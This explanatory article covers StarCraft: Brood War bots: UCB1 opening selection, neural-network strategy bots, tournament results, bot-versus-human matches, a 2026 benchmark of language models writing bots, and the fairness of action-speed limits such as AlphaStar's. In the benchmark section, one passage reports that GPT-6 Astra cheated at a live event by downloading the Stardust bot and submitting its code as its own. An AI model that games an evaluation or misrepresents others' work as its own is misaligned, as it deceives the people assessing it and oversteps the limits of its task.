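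This leaves the bot with a familiar problem in statistics. It should mostly play the opening that has done best, but an opening that lost its first two games may only have been unlucky. A rule called UCB1 handles this by giving each opening a score, and the bot plays the one with the highest. TorchCraftAI's *cherrypi::model::score Namespace Reference*, part of the documentation for CherryPi's code, gives the formula as

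score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of games with this opening, w is how many of them the bot won, and N is the number of games with all openings. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for openings that the bot has not tried much, and it shrinks each time the bot plays the opening. CherryPi's programmers also included other rules, such as one that chooses partly at random, in proportion to how likely each opening is to be the best.

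McRave, by now a Zerg bot, is a good example of how this works out. It played 288 games against BananaBrain, a Protoss bot, in the 2023 AIIDE competition, using a version from the year before. Scott lists the results in *AIIDE 2023 what McRave learned*. With one opening McRave won 18 per cent of 203 games, and with the other 5 per cent of 85. UCB1 would score them as follows:

- 0.18 + √(2 × 5.66 / 203) = 0.18 + 0.236 = 0.416
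- 0.05 + √(2 × 5.66 / 85) = 0.05 + 0.365 = 0.415

So after 288 games the rule gives almost equal preference to an opening that wins 18 per cent of the time and one that wins 5 per cent.

Scott's analysis doesn't name the rule McRave uses, but the numbers point to UCB1 for at least part of the choice. Under UCB1 the scores should end up nearly equal, because playing the opening with the highest score lowers its bonus until another one catches up. McRave builds its openings from three parts, as Scott worked out in *AIIDE 2020* and McRave's author confirmed in a comment. The first part is whether to build a second Hatchery (the Zerg main building) before the Spawning Pool or after it. Grouping the 2023 games by that choice gives these scores:

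| Opponent | Hatchery first | Score | Pool first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BananaBrain | 203 games, 18% won | 0.42 | 85 games, 5% won | 0.42 |
| Stardust | 152 games, 6% won | 0.33 | 137 games, 4% won | 0.33 |
| PurpleWave | 239 games, 45% won | 0.67 | 51 games, 20% won | 0.67 |
| Dragon | 41 games, 39% won | 0.92 | 249 games, 69% won | 0.90 |

Another rule is unlikely to have produced this. The third part, which army to build next, does not fit UCB1. Against UAlbertaBot, McRave always built the Pool first and varied only the army. It won 35 per cent of 206 games with one army and 32 per cent of 84 with the other. UCB1 would score these at 0.58 and 0.69, so it would have played the second army far more often than McRave did.

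A bot can lose games by trying out different openings. McRave would have won about 11 more of its 288 games against BananaBrain if it had played the better opening every time, assuming BananaBrain did not adapt. The losses grow with the number of openings to try. In its last 200 games against BananaBrain, Microwave played 60 openings, most of them only a few times, and won 4 per cent of the games. *Steamhammer 1.4.2 opening selection by the opponent model* describes a rule that explores less. After five exploratory games, the bot mostly chose openings that had won before, with an occasional experiment.

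Play gets more complicated when both bots are learning. In 2023 the Terran bot Dragon lost a series of games to Steamhammer, then found that a late attack with many workers beat it. Steamhammer switched to openings that beat the worker attack, Dragon looked for something that beat those, and so on for 288 games. Neither bot understood what the other was doing. Scott says the results of Overkill, another Zerg bot that uses UCB, show that learning can substitute for scouting, because Overkill learned to make early Zerglings against opponents that rush without having to recognise a rush.

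### Bots that learn strategy

Learning which opening to play does not change the openings themselves. Since 2018 several teams have tried to replace more of the script with a trained neural network.

LastOrder was the most ambitious of these attempts with good figures. Its network chooses among 54 actions, such as producing Zerglings, expanding, or raiding the enemy's second base with Mutalisks. It estimates how much each action would help it win and usually picks the best. The current view of the game is not enough to judge this because of the fog of war, so the network uses an LSTM, a component that carries information forward from earlier in the game in ten-second steps.

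Xu and colleagues trained the network by trial and error, using 1,000 machines to run 500 games at once. At first the bot lost every game against strong opponents, which gave it nothing to learn from. They therefore replaced the plain result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) with one based on the game's own scoring:

reward = (own score − enemy score) / (the larger of the two)

LastOrder's reward also shrank as the game went on. Before that adjustment, losing by 40,000 points to 50,000 counted as −0.2 and losing by 10,000 to 50,000 counted as −0.8, so the network could learn to lose less badly before it learned to win. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, LastOrder's win rate stayed at about zero against Ximp, a Protoss bot that defends heavily while it prepares Carriers, its strongest flying ships. With the score-based reward, LastOrder learned to expand quickly while Ximp was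 defending and then to build Scourges, small flyers that destroy Carriers by crashing into them.

After training against all 28 bots from the 2017 AIIDE competition, LastOrder won 83 per cent of more than 8,000 games against them. It won more than it lost against 26 of the 28. But in the 2018 competition, the same version came 11th of 25.

The 83 per cent came from an easier test, which explains part of the difference. LastOrder had trained against those same opponents, and the team had prevented them from learning between games. Xu and colleagues give two other reasons. The first is that their network chose only the strategy, while hand-written code controlled the units, and six of the 2018 entrants controlled their units so much better that a good strategy was not enough. The second is that only four of the 28 training opponents were Terran, and LastOrder did badly against two new Terran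 bots. It won about 75 per cent of its games against the rest of the new bots.

In earlier results, Iron, a Terran bot, won 98.7 per cent of its games against LastOrder. Iron would block a choke point with a building, and LastOrder's hand-written code did not detect that the path was closed. LastOrder's army walked up to the building and died there, whatever its network had selected to build.

CherryPi used its network for a narrower decision, choosing among build orders that its programmers had written. During a game, the network estimated the chance of winning with each one, and the bot switched if another build order's estimate exceeded the current one's by more than a set margin. In one game against SAIDA, the winner of the 2018 AIIDE competition, CherryPi's estimated chance of winning dropped in the fourth minute, when it detected SAIDA's expansion and first soldiers. The estimate recovered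 a minute later, after CherryPi's Hydralisks held off an attack.

Facebook's team had trained the network against publicly available bots, but could not train it against the new versions it would meet in the competition. The competition version of CherryPi won 17 per cent of its games against SAIDA. The team then trained it again with SAIDA among the opponents and added an opening. Jonas Gehring reported on the project's blog that CherryPi now won 55 to 60 per cent. So the method could work well against an opponent it had practised against, but this is weaker evidence that it would do well in the next competition.

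More recent projects have been smaller. In *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*, Krištofík and Hanková (2025) extracted strategies from STARDATA, a large collection of human replays, by recording selected features of the game at important moments. A bot that plays these strategies won 56 per cent of its games and held a rank of C on the BASIL ladder, where bots play one another continuously. They describe this as a significant improvement on their previous attempts. The rank is probably more useful than the win rate, because ladders tend to match similar opponents.

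O'Connor, Lee and Parker (2025), in *NeuroPAL*, evolved a network instead of training one. Their program starts with a population of simple networks, keeps those that play best, and produces variations of them, changing the connections as well as their strengths. Results of single games vary a lot, so judging each network by 10 games is quick but unreliable, and judging it by 50 is slow. They used 10 games for 15 generations, then 50 games for one, and used the more reliable result to adjust the scores in the generations that followed. The networks began to play effectively within 20,000 evaluations, while the usual method took at least 40,000. Some learned to build Barracks near the enemy's base, a trick that human players also use. But the networks played only as Terrans, on one map, against StarCraft's own Terran computer player, and Steamhammer's code carried out their decisions. The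 experiment is evidence of how quickly the method works, but gives very little indication of how the networks would do against a good bot.

### Why hand-written programs stayed ahead

MIT Technology Review reported one AIIDE result under the title *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*, and hand-written bots kept winning after that. SAIDA relied mainly on rules. Stardust is a C++ program that uses standard components for terrain analysis and combat simulation.

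The main reason seems to be that most learned bots learned only one part of the game. LastOrder, CherryPi and NeuroPAL used networks to choose strategy and relied on hand-written code to carry it out. Their networks could not make up for poor unit control or for an army that gets stuck at a wall. A programmer who notices the army getting stuck can fix it in an afternoon. Xu and colleagues listed learning to control single units as future work and said that how to do this for large armies in real time was an open question.

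The learned bots were also short of good opponents to train against. LastOrder learned from whatever the 2017 field did, including its mistakes. Xu and colleagues noticed that if a bug left an opponent's army stuck, the network would get a high reward for beating it and might learn the wrong lesson. Self-play would have avoided this, but they would first have had to write code to control all three races.

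Developers also improve hand-written bots by borrowing each other's code, since the main competitions publish every entrant's source. Scott built Steamhammer from UAlbertaBot, and bmnielsen built Locutus from Steamhammer. In 2018, two of the bots whose unit control was too good for LastOrder were modified copies of Locutus. There were so many such copies that when bmnielsen released Stardust, the successor to Locutus, its licence forbade anyone to enter a modified copy without written permission. A team that starts with an untrained neural network doesn't benefit from this shared code.

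Writing a bot by hand has drawbacks. Stardust's author says it is mostly optimised for tournaments against other bots. By 2023 Scott thought Stardust was strong but brittle, because its win rate against BananaBrain ranged from 14 to 86 per cent depending on the map.

"Hand-written" is also becoming a less accurate description. In October 2026, Scott noted in *Steamhammer* that one version of his bot was rated lower than its predecessor, although it played better, because its rivals had improved rapidly in recent months. He thought AI coding was the likely cause. If he is right, the bots still run on rules and simulations, but people no longer write all of them.

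## How strong are Brood War bots, against one another and against professionals?

Brood War bots have played tens of thousands of tournament games against one another but very few against strong human players. Their strength relative to one another is therefore fairly well established, but their strength against people is known only roughly, mostly from evidence that predates 2018.

### Tournaments and ladders

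Most rankings of Brood War bots come from three annual tournaments. The oldest, at the AIIDE conference, is a round robin. Every bot plays every other bot once on one map, then once on the next, and so on until time runs out. The organisers drop the last round if it is incomplete and rank the bots by win percentage, with no play-offs, as the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition explained in 2015.

The first AIIDE tournament, in 2010, was a knockout of about 60 games, and some entrants complained that the result depended on the luck of the draw. Software that starts games automatically removed that problem. According to Čertický and colleagues, the 2011 tournament had 2,340 games and the 2017 one had 41,580, played on 14 virtual machines over two weeks. The extra games matter when bots are close, as the top three were in 2017, when they won 83.1, 82.5 and 81.5 per cent of their games. For a bot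 that wins about 80 per cent of the time, the margin of chance error is roughly seven percentage points either way over 30 games, but under one point over the 2,970 games each bot played that year.

The tournament at the CIG conference, now called the Conference on Games, differs from AIIDE mainly in keeping its maps secret. AIIDE entrants know the maps months ahead and can write map-specific instructions into their bots, but CIG entrants cannot. In 2014 CIG used twenty maps. This seems to have made little difference at the top, because IceBot, Ximp, LetaBot and Aiur took the first four places in the same order at both events, with mostly identical programs. In 2015 CIG let authors enter several bots and keep their code private. Churchill calls allowing several bots controversial, because one could deliberately lose to another by the same author, though nobody detected this.

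The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) began in 2011 as coursework for 50 students at Comenius University in Bratislava and soon opened to everyone. It runs a tournament each winter and a ladder for the rest of the year, and it streams the games one at a time. In the 2017/18 tournament, 78 bots played each other twice, and the sixteen with the most wins entered a double-elimination bracket. Facebook's CherryPi lost 0–3 to KillerBot, then won every match until it met KillerBot again in the final, which it won 4–2. Čertický and colleagues attribute the win to what CherryPi had recorded from the earlier games. That may be right, but luck could also have mattered over only six games.

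The BASIL ladder has no season, and it publishes Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A bot rated R should beat a bot rated S with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)),

so only the difference between the ratings counts. In October 2026, according to Scott's page on *Steamhammer*, his bot had a rating of 2929 when it played Zerg and 2806 when it played a random race. The gap of 123 points means that the first version should win about 67 per cent of games against the second.

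Steamhammer's rating of 2929 cannot be compared with the 2875 that Hsu calculated for Deep Blue against Kasparov, because the two numbers come from separate groups of players. A BASIL rating also cannot be converted into a human StarCraft rating unless enough humans play the same bots.

### The 2021 results

The 2021 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition had ten entrants and 150 rounds, so each pair of bots played up to 150 games, fifteen on each of ten maps.

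| Bot | Games | Wins | Losses | Win % | Wins over Stardust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stardust | 1,350 | 1,291 | 59 | 95.6 | – |
| BananaBrain | 1,350 | 1,076 | 274 | 79.7 | 24 |
| Dragon | 1,350 | 691 | 659 | 51.2 | 3 |
| Steamhammer | 1,346 | 670 | 676 | 49.8 | 0 |
| McRave | 1,350 | 563 | 787 | 41.7 | 8 |
| WillyT | 1,347 | 553 | 794 | 41.1 | 7 |
| Microwave | 1,349 | 549 | 800 | 40.7 | 0 |
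| DaQin | 1,350 | 535 | 815 | 39.6 | 14 |
| FreshMeat | 1,345 | 452 | 893 | 33.6 | 1 |
| UAlbertaBot | 1,337 | 357 | 980 | 26.7 | 2 |

On every map, Stardust won at least 121 of its 135 games, so its lead did not come from a few favourable maps. It lost 59 games in all, 24 of them to the runner-up, BananaBrain. The bots below these two were much closer together, and a small improvement could have moved any of them several places.

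The most recent detailed results appear to be from 2023, when only nine bots took part. *AIIDE 2023* lists BananaBrain first with 84.5 per cent, Stardust second with 83.4 and PurpleWave third with 57.7. The competition ran again in 2024, and AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* invited entries for 2026.

### What a win rate among bots measures

A bot's win rate depends on which other bots enter, so it can change while the bot stays the same. UAlbertaBot won the 2013 AIIDE competition, but when the organisers entered the same version in 2014, it came seventh. The Terran bot Iron won 81.5 per cent of its games in 2017 and 52.1 per cent in 2019, against a different field, according to the competition's slides, *AIIDE 2019 Starcraft AI Competition*.

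The average also rewards beating weak bots every time. In 2015 UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against each of the other 21 entrants, yet came fourth. It played a random race, and against some of the lowest-ranked bots one of its three races always lost, so it won only two in three games against them. The winner, tscmoo, lost most of its games against UAlbertaBot but did better against the rest. In 2023 Stardust won 52 per cent of its games against BananaBrain and, as Scott noted on his Starcraft AI Blog, had a winning record against everyone else too. BananaBrain finished first because it beat most of the others by larger margins. The gap between them, 1.1 percentage points over roughly 2,300 games each, is about what one would expect from chance.

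Bots can also beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. In 2011 Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. In 2021 DaQin won 110 of 150 games against Steamhammer, Steamhammer won 81 against McRave, and McRave won 119 against DaQin. UAlbertaBot came last that year and still beat McRave 94 times out of 150. In 2017 all of the top ten bots could be placed in one such circle, with the seventh-placed bot beating the winner.

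A bot may owe its record to a style that other bots handle badly and a person would handle easily. So if Stardust beats McRave, and McRave beats most amateurs, it doesn't follow that Stardust beats most amateurs. (The claim about McRave and amateurs is only an example, since nobody has measured it.)

The length of the tournament also matters, because many bots learn from one round to the next which openings work. Iron, which did no learning, led the 2017 competition for most of its 110 rounds, until ZZZKBot and PurpleWave overtook it at about round 85. In 2023 BananaBrain passed Stardust at about round 145 of 290. Bots can also lose games while they learn. In 2012 UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60 to 68.6 per cent as it learned that its two new openings were poor and its old Zealot rush was best. It came third, and Churchill writes that it would have come second if it had never tried the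 new openings. These results give little idea of how a bot would do against a person, who would not play it for 145 rounds while it learned.

Bots sometimes lose for reasons unrelated to StarCraft skill. In 2013 Ximp crashed in every game it played on one map and would otherwise have finished third. In 2021, 145 of McRave's losses, nearly a fifth of the total, were for exceeding the limits on thinking time.

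### Early games against people

Brood War bots first played a public match against an expert at the 2010 AIIDE conference. Their opponent, =DoGo=, had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games. *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), by EIS, the Santa Cruz laboratory that ran the event, reports that he could beat the best bots in the competition. In one game he played Protoss against Krasi0, the Terran bot that had come second.

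Most StarCraft players are much weaker than =DoGo=, and the gaming site Kotaku had claimed that most casual players would lose to the bots. In EIS's *Man vs Bot*, a member of the laboratory tested this claim by playing the winner of each of the four tournaments. The player was experienced but, by their own account, nowhere near professional level.

| Tournament | Bot | Human wins | Bot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
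| Small fights on flat ground | FreSCBot | 2 | 6 |
| Small fights on uneven ground | FreSCBot | 3 | 0 |
| Simplified game, no fog of war | MimicBot | 2 | 1 |
| Full game | Overmind | 3 | 0 |

The bot won only when the contest came down to controlling units in the open. On a map with ramps and obstacles, the same human used the terrain to beat it. The human played Overmind, the Berkeley bot, once with each race. The Terran game was the hardest, because Overmind's Mutalisks constantly attacked the base and kept the player away from the bot's expansions for a long time. The Protoss and Zerg games went better for the human, since Overmind could not cope with early Zealots or fast Zerglings.

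Accounts conflict on whether Overmind beat a stronger opponent, Oriol Vinyals. Vinyals had been one of Spain's best players as a teenager, was a doctoral student at Berkeley and a member of the Overmind team, and later helped lead DeepMind's AlphaStar project. Reports from the time suggest that Overmind did not beat him, at least in match play. The organisers named =DoGo= as the expert in the public match, did not mention Vinyals, and concluded that even the best bots could not beat an expert. According to an article on the trade site Game Developer, test games against an unnamed former professional showed that the winning bot was not yet at expert level, although it could beat most casual players.

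Overmind may still have beaten Vinyals in practice games in the laboratory, which would not be surprising in long games, where its Mutalisks were most effective. But Vinyals was a member of the bot's own team, and practice games against him were not contests under agreed conditions. Having lost 3–0 to an amateur, Overmind was hardly ready for such a contest.

AIIDE held further exhibition matches in 2012 and 2015, with an expert playing that year's top bots in 2015. Churchill's history links to recordings of the matches but gives no scores. In the 2015 games, UAlbertaBot walked its Marines into range of Dragoons, and tscmoo's Hydralisks scattered.

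In 2013, Ontañón and colleagues gave the best estimate of the gap between bots and human players. They put the top bots at D to D+, near the bottom of the iCCup ladder, where average amateurs held C+ to B and professionals A− to A+. This estimate is more useful than any tournament result from those years because the ladder's scale comes from games between people. It is also consistent with the 2010 games.

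### Song Byung-gu in Seoul

The only documented match between Brood War bots and a top professional took place at Sejong University in Seoul on 31 October 2017. Song Byung-gu, the former World Cyber Games champion, played one game each against Facebook's CherryPi, ZZZKBot from Australia, tscmoo from Norway and Sejong's own MJ Bot. Song won all four in under 27 minutes of play.

The selected bots were strong. ZZZKBot had won that year's AIIDE competition with 83 per cent of its 2,966 games. CherryPi had come sixth, and went on to win SSCAIT a few months later. Nobody limited how fast the bots could give orders.

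Song won all four games, but he would have done so about 32 per cent of the time even if each bot had had a one-in-four chance of beating him. The score alone therefore shows that he was stronger but not by how much. The games were also short, averaging less than seven minutes, while a typical game between people lasts about 25 minutes and games between bots in the 2021 AIIDE competition averaged just over 12. Professionals do sometimes lose in seven minutes to a surprise attack, but such a short average over four games against four different programs suggests a wide gap.

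Kasparov's six-game match against Deep Blue in 1997 was a much better test of a machine, and nobody has arranged a similar match for a Brood War bot. A longer match would be worth holding only after a bot had won a game or two against a professional.

### Why the bots lost

Bots lost mainly because they could not change their plans well enough during a game. Most bots follow a scripted strategy and can respond to something unexpected only if their programmer thought of it. In its Protoss game against the EIS player, Overmind scouted quite early and had the chance to see a Zealot attack coming, but it had no instructions for responding. It still built its Spawning Pool late, after making twelve workers rather than nine, and the Zealots arrived before it had enough Zerglings.

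Some bots do adjust to their opponents. McRave builds Observers when it finds enemies that can become invisible, CherryPi could switch between build orders, and Dragon adapts its army to the units its opponent makes. But each of these reactions covers only one kind of surprise, and a good player will look for another. Steamhammer has a defence against an early attack by workers but none against the late one that Dragon found by trial and error, as Scott explains in *AIIDE 2023*. Dragon won 44 per cent of 171 games with the late attack. A human who noticed the gap could exploit it in fewer games.

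A second weakness is that bots are easy to bluff. Some bots decide whether to fight by simulating the battle with the enemy units they know about. An opponent can make such a bot retreat by showing it a large army, or lure it into attacking by hiding half the army. In 2015, an opponent held off UAlbertaBot's army just by matching its number of Zealots. People fall for bluffs too, but they also consider why the enemy has not attacked yet, which a simulation that only compares units leaves out.

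Bots also adapt much more slowly than people, partly because in the AIIDE competition they can use the result of a game only in a later round. InfestedArtosis, the weakest entrant in 2023, is an extreme case. Its win rate rose by 3.1 percentage points after round 100, more than any other bot's, and finished at 8.3 per cent. The human EIS player needed one defeat to find an answer to MimicBot, which copies its opponent's build order and tries to steal its opponent's gas. The player lost the first game with Dragoons, which need gas. In the second, the player made Zealots, which do not, stopped collecting gas, and had slightly more soldiers as a result.

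Kasparov beat Deep Blue in much the same way in 1996, and IBM's team responded by changing the machine. Nobody has made similar changes to Brood War bots during an exhibition, and the games in Seoul ended too quickly for such changes to have made a difference.

### Since 2017

The bots have improved since Song played them. UAlbertaBot, the 2013 champion, finished last in 2021 even though its authors had rewritten nearly all of it. Stardust won 148 of their 150 games, which implies a gap of about 750 Elo points. Gaps between bots may not carry over to games against people, so adding this one to the old iCCup estimate would not establish that Stardust plays at professional level. Stardust's author optimised it mostly for playing other bots, and part of its advantage over UAlbertaBot probably comes from being designed around what such bots do.

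No match between a Brood War bot and a top professional is on record after 2017. SCHNAIL, a platform that lets people play the bots from their own computers, has made casual games easier to arrange but has not led to a recorded match of that kind. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's organisers still write on its home page, which announces the end of the 2024 event, that the best human players have the upper hand and that this will probably change. This is their judgement, not a test result. It was probably right about Stardust in 2021. By late 2026 it is harder to be sure, because Scott reports that the bots on BASIL have improved rapidly in recent months and nobody has published a test of them against strong players.

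### Bots written by language models

Scott suspects that AI coding is behind the recent improvement. A new benchmark, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), gives some idea of how well language models can write bots on their own. Ten models each had one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. Each model could compile its bot, play practice games against opponents of different strengths, and read a transcript of each game with the timing of buildings and a summary of the fights. The code it had when the hour ended was its entry.

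Each model did this five times, which produced 50 bots. They played a round robin with nine bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Each pair played six games, all Protoss against Protoss, on three maps. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to the results and rescaled them so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first place among the models.

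The first version, of September 2026, had two drawbacks. Its ratings depended on which other models took part, and every model had to work in the same third-party software. In the second, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, nine models used their own companies' coding tools, nearly all at the highest reasoning setting. Each model's bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten written by people and three demonstration bots, instead of playing the other models' bots. A bot's score was the percentage of games it won.

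GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores of 37 to 39. A bot that won every game against the three demonstration bots and lost all the others would score 23, so these bots were also winning a fair number of games against human-written opponents, though mostly the middling ones.

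GPT-6 Astra's bots won 7 per cent of their games against the best three bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and no other model did better. At 18 games per pair, 7 per cent is about 19 wins in 270, equivalent to an Elo gap of roughly 450 points.

The comparison is uneven in both directions. Stardust dates from 2020 and its author has worked on it for years, while the models had an hour. But the models received a skeleton bot that could mine, the source code of the demonstration bots, and two of the libraries that human programmers use, a combat simulator and a map analyser. McPheeters points out that the conditions were also easier than in a real tournament. With only two starting positions on each map, a bot knows where its enemy is without scouting. It also needs to prepare for only one of the three races.

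The benchmark blocked access to the internet, where the code of the best bots is freely available. In a separate live event in early October, GPT-6 Astra downloaded the bot Stardust and submitted that bot's code as its own, and McPheeters then restored the model's earlier code, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026).

The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents during its hour. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early, while their bots were still losing, and the weakest models rarely or never did. With nine models this is only suggestive, and stronger models may be better at both choosing opponents and writing code. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Luck also played a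 part, since Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart under the same rules.

McPheeters expects the models to do better with more than an hour and plans versions of the benchmark that allow it.

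## How fast may a machine act if its contest with a human is to be fair?

In 1997, how quickly Deep Blue could move a chess piece was not a concern, because a member of IBM's team moved the pieces for it and a second more or less made no difference at tournament pace. In StarCraft, giving orders takes up much of a player's time, and a program that connects directly to the game can give them faster than any human. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, David Churchill says the game is "almost like playing chess while playing soccer".

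### How fast orders win fights

Suppose two groups of four identical soldiers meet. Each soldier fires once a second and dies after four hits, and each group fires at one enemy at a time. If neither player gives further orders, the two groups wipe each other out.

Now suppose one player pulls each soldier back after its third hit, so that the enemy has to aim at a fresh one, and that soldiers who have stepped back can still shoot. This player's four soldiers kill one enemy a second, so the enemy fires four shots in the first second, then three, two and one, or ten in all. The four soldiers can take twelve hits, three each, before any of them dies, so three well-timed orders are enough to win without losing a soldier.

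The timing is hard because the enemy's shots arrive a quarter of a second apart in the first second, so the player has that long to notice the third hit and move the right soldier. A person might manage it once, but not for thirty soldiers in two places. Korzekwa notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, that simple StarCraft II bots had for years steered dozens of units one by one in ways no human can, although they could not beat a highly skilled player.

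### Actions, delays and views

Effective APM leaves out the useless commands that ordinary APM counts, such as a second identical click. Adding as many of these as possible in a game against StarCraft II's built-in opponent raised Korzekwa's average from the usual 50 APM to 130, and the game went about as well as an earlier one without them. But it isn't always clear which commands are useless, since a player who flicks between two groups of units may be checking on both.

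Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the player's response to it. It includes the time a person takes to see the event, decide what to do and move the hand, or the time a program takes to receive the data, compute an answer and send it back.

A program can also see more of the map at once than a person can. A human has to move the camera to look beyond one screen, but a program can read a list of every unit on the map that isn't hidden by the fog of war. This saves it the actions that a person spends on looking around, and makes it much easier to fight in several places at once.

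### 19,000 actions a minute

In Seoul in 2017, the Norwegian bot tscmoo reached 19,000 actions a minute (APM). That is 317 a second, or about 13 in every frame, and more than 60 times as fast as a professional at 300 APM. A bot with 100 units can reach 18,000 APM just by giving each unit three new orders a second. The 19,000 figure was probably a peak, since Fudzilla reports that the bot reached it "at one point".

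Song Byung-gu beat a bot that could give thirteen orders a frame. Such speed is not much use to a bot that chooses its fights badly. According to BBC News, he called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" but thought they lost because they were too cautious. In an interview quoted by Digital Trends, he said that professionals start a fight only when they have a chance of winning it.

So speed alone did not decide the games in Seoul. But those games are poor evidence of how much speed would help a program that could also plan, and such a program appeared a little over a year later.

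### Ways to slow a machine down

The most obvious limit, a cap on average actions per minute (APM), still allows very fast bursts. A cap of 300 APM allows 3,000 actions in a ten-minute game. A program that takes 100 a minute for the first nine minutes has 2,100 left, and if it uses them all in a ten-second battle, it acts at 12,600 APM. A program that has learned to win will tend to save its actions for the moments when they matter most, even without deliberately planning to.

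A cap over a short window is much stricter. Allowing 25 actions in any five seconds also works out at 300 APM, but the program can no longer save up unused actions. It can still use all 25 in the first half-second and then wait. The limit also has to apply to every five-second span, because with fixed, back-to-back periods a program can use 25 actions at the end of one and 25 at the start of the next, for 50 almost at once.

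Adding a delay makes a player's orders late but does not limit their number. If the player with the four soldiers could respond only after 300 milliseconds, the fourth shot would land before the wounded soldier moved. A program can partly make up for the delay by predicting, for example by counting hits and ordering the retreat early.

Limiting a program to a camera view forces it to choose where to look. This works best with a cap on actions that includes camera movements, because looking around then uses up actions, as it does for a person.

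Finally, a designer could make a program's clicks less accurate by adding random errors that grow as it speeds up. People also lose accuracy when they hurry. Psychologists describe this with Fitts's law, which says that the time needed to hit a target of width W at distance D rises with log₂(2D/W), so halving the width adds as much time as doubling the distance. This might be the most human-like of the limits, but it requires a good model of professionals' hand movements in battle.

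### AlphaStar's burst of speed

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), each 5–0. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and people began arguing about AlphaStar's speed almost immediately.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, reports that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, with an average reaction delay of 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's.

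DeepMind had used human statistics to cap AlphaStar at 600 actions per minute over five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over a minute. The five-second cap allowed 50 actions. Human players do reach that rate, but they use many of those actions for other purposes.

Korzekwa went through the replays to see what the players were doing at their peaks. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had the lower average (180 against 270) and the lower five-second peak (495 against 615). MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching repeatedly between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It was moving units individually, choosing the weakest targets and lifting enemy units off the ground with a special ability, while giving a few orders at its base.

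Korzekwa measured five-second peaks in 15 replays of games between professionals. Players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Excluding pointless clicks and production orders, none clearly exceeded 450 in combat. Even the fastest human bursts included easy actions. Serral, one of the best players at the time, gave 100 commands in ten seconds, about a third of them by holding down a key. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it made no pointless clicks.

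Korzekwa acknowledged that the measurements depended on one person's judgement of when a player was fighting, and that the software could misplace events by a few seconds. The gap between 450 and 500 would not mean much on its own. But AlphaStar's actions were also accurate and nearly all useful, so the real gap was probably wider than the measured one. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than its critics thought.

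DeepMind disagreed, saying that AlphaStar had won through better decisions in strategy and unit control, not through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". Its main evidence was a second version that had to move a camera. After seven days of training, this agent exceeded 7,000 on DeepMind's internal version of StarCraft II's rating scale and was almost as strong as one that saw the whole visible map.

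That is reasonable evidence about the camera but hardly any about clicking. DeepMind compared programs with other programs, and does not report giving either version a lower cap on its actions. If both could fight in superhuman bursts, we can't tell from their similar ratings how much the bursts mattered against people. AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did, but that rate doesn't show what it did in a battle.

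TLO's later account supports the critics. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he said that AlphaStar's style before the tighter limits was "a little bit degenerate", and that it would often favour a single type of unit and end the game with one perfectly executed attack. MaNa also attributed his defeats to the program's mechanics. Strategy may still have played some part, but the researcher Vanessa Volz raised a different doubt in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. Some of AlphaStar's choices, such as building unusually many of one unit, were unfamiliar to the professionals and may have surprised them rather than out-thought them.

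### The camera version loses

On the day of the announcement, MaNa played the camera version live and won. It was tempting to conclude that AlphaStar lost as soon as it had to look at the game as a person does. Korzekwa considers three explanations:

- The program could not cope with the camera. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army.
- It had not trained for long enough. It had as much training as the versions that beat TLO, and in DeepMind's internal games those had lost 94 per cent of the time to the versions that beat MaNa.
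- It had an obvious weakness all along, and MaNa found it in his sixth game. He kept raiding its base, and the program mismanaged its army in response.

Korzekwa thinks the first two possibilities are more likely. A single game isn't enough to tell them apart, and the third would have nothing to do with fairness. Deep Blue's opponents had also found weaknesses by playing it repeatedly.

### The tighter limits of the Nature study

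DeepMind then changed the conditions, with advice from professionals and Blizzard, and tested a new version anonymously on the public StarCraft II ladder. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019) describes the limits.

| | Games against TLO and MaNa | Nature study |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in five seconds | up to 50 | up to 22, not counting duplicates |
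| View | everything outside the fog of war | camera |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | 110 ms to act, plus the wait until the next look |

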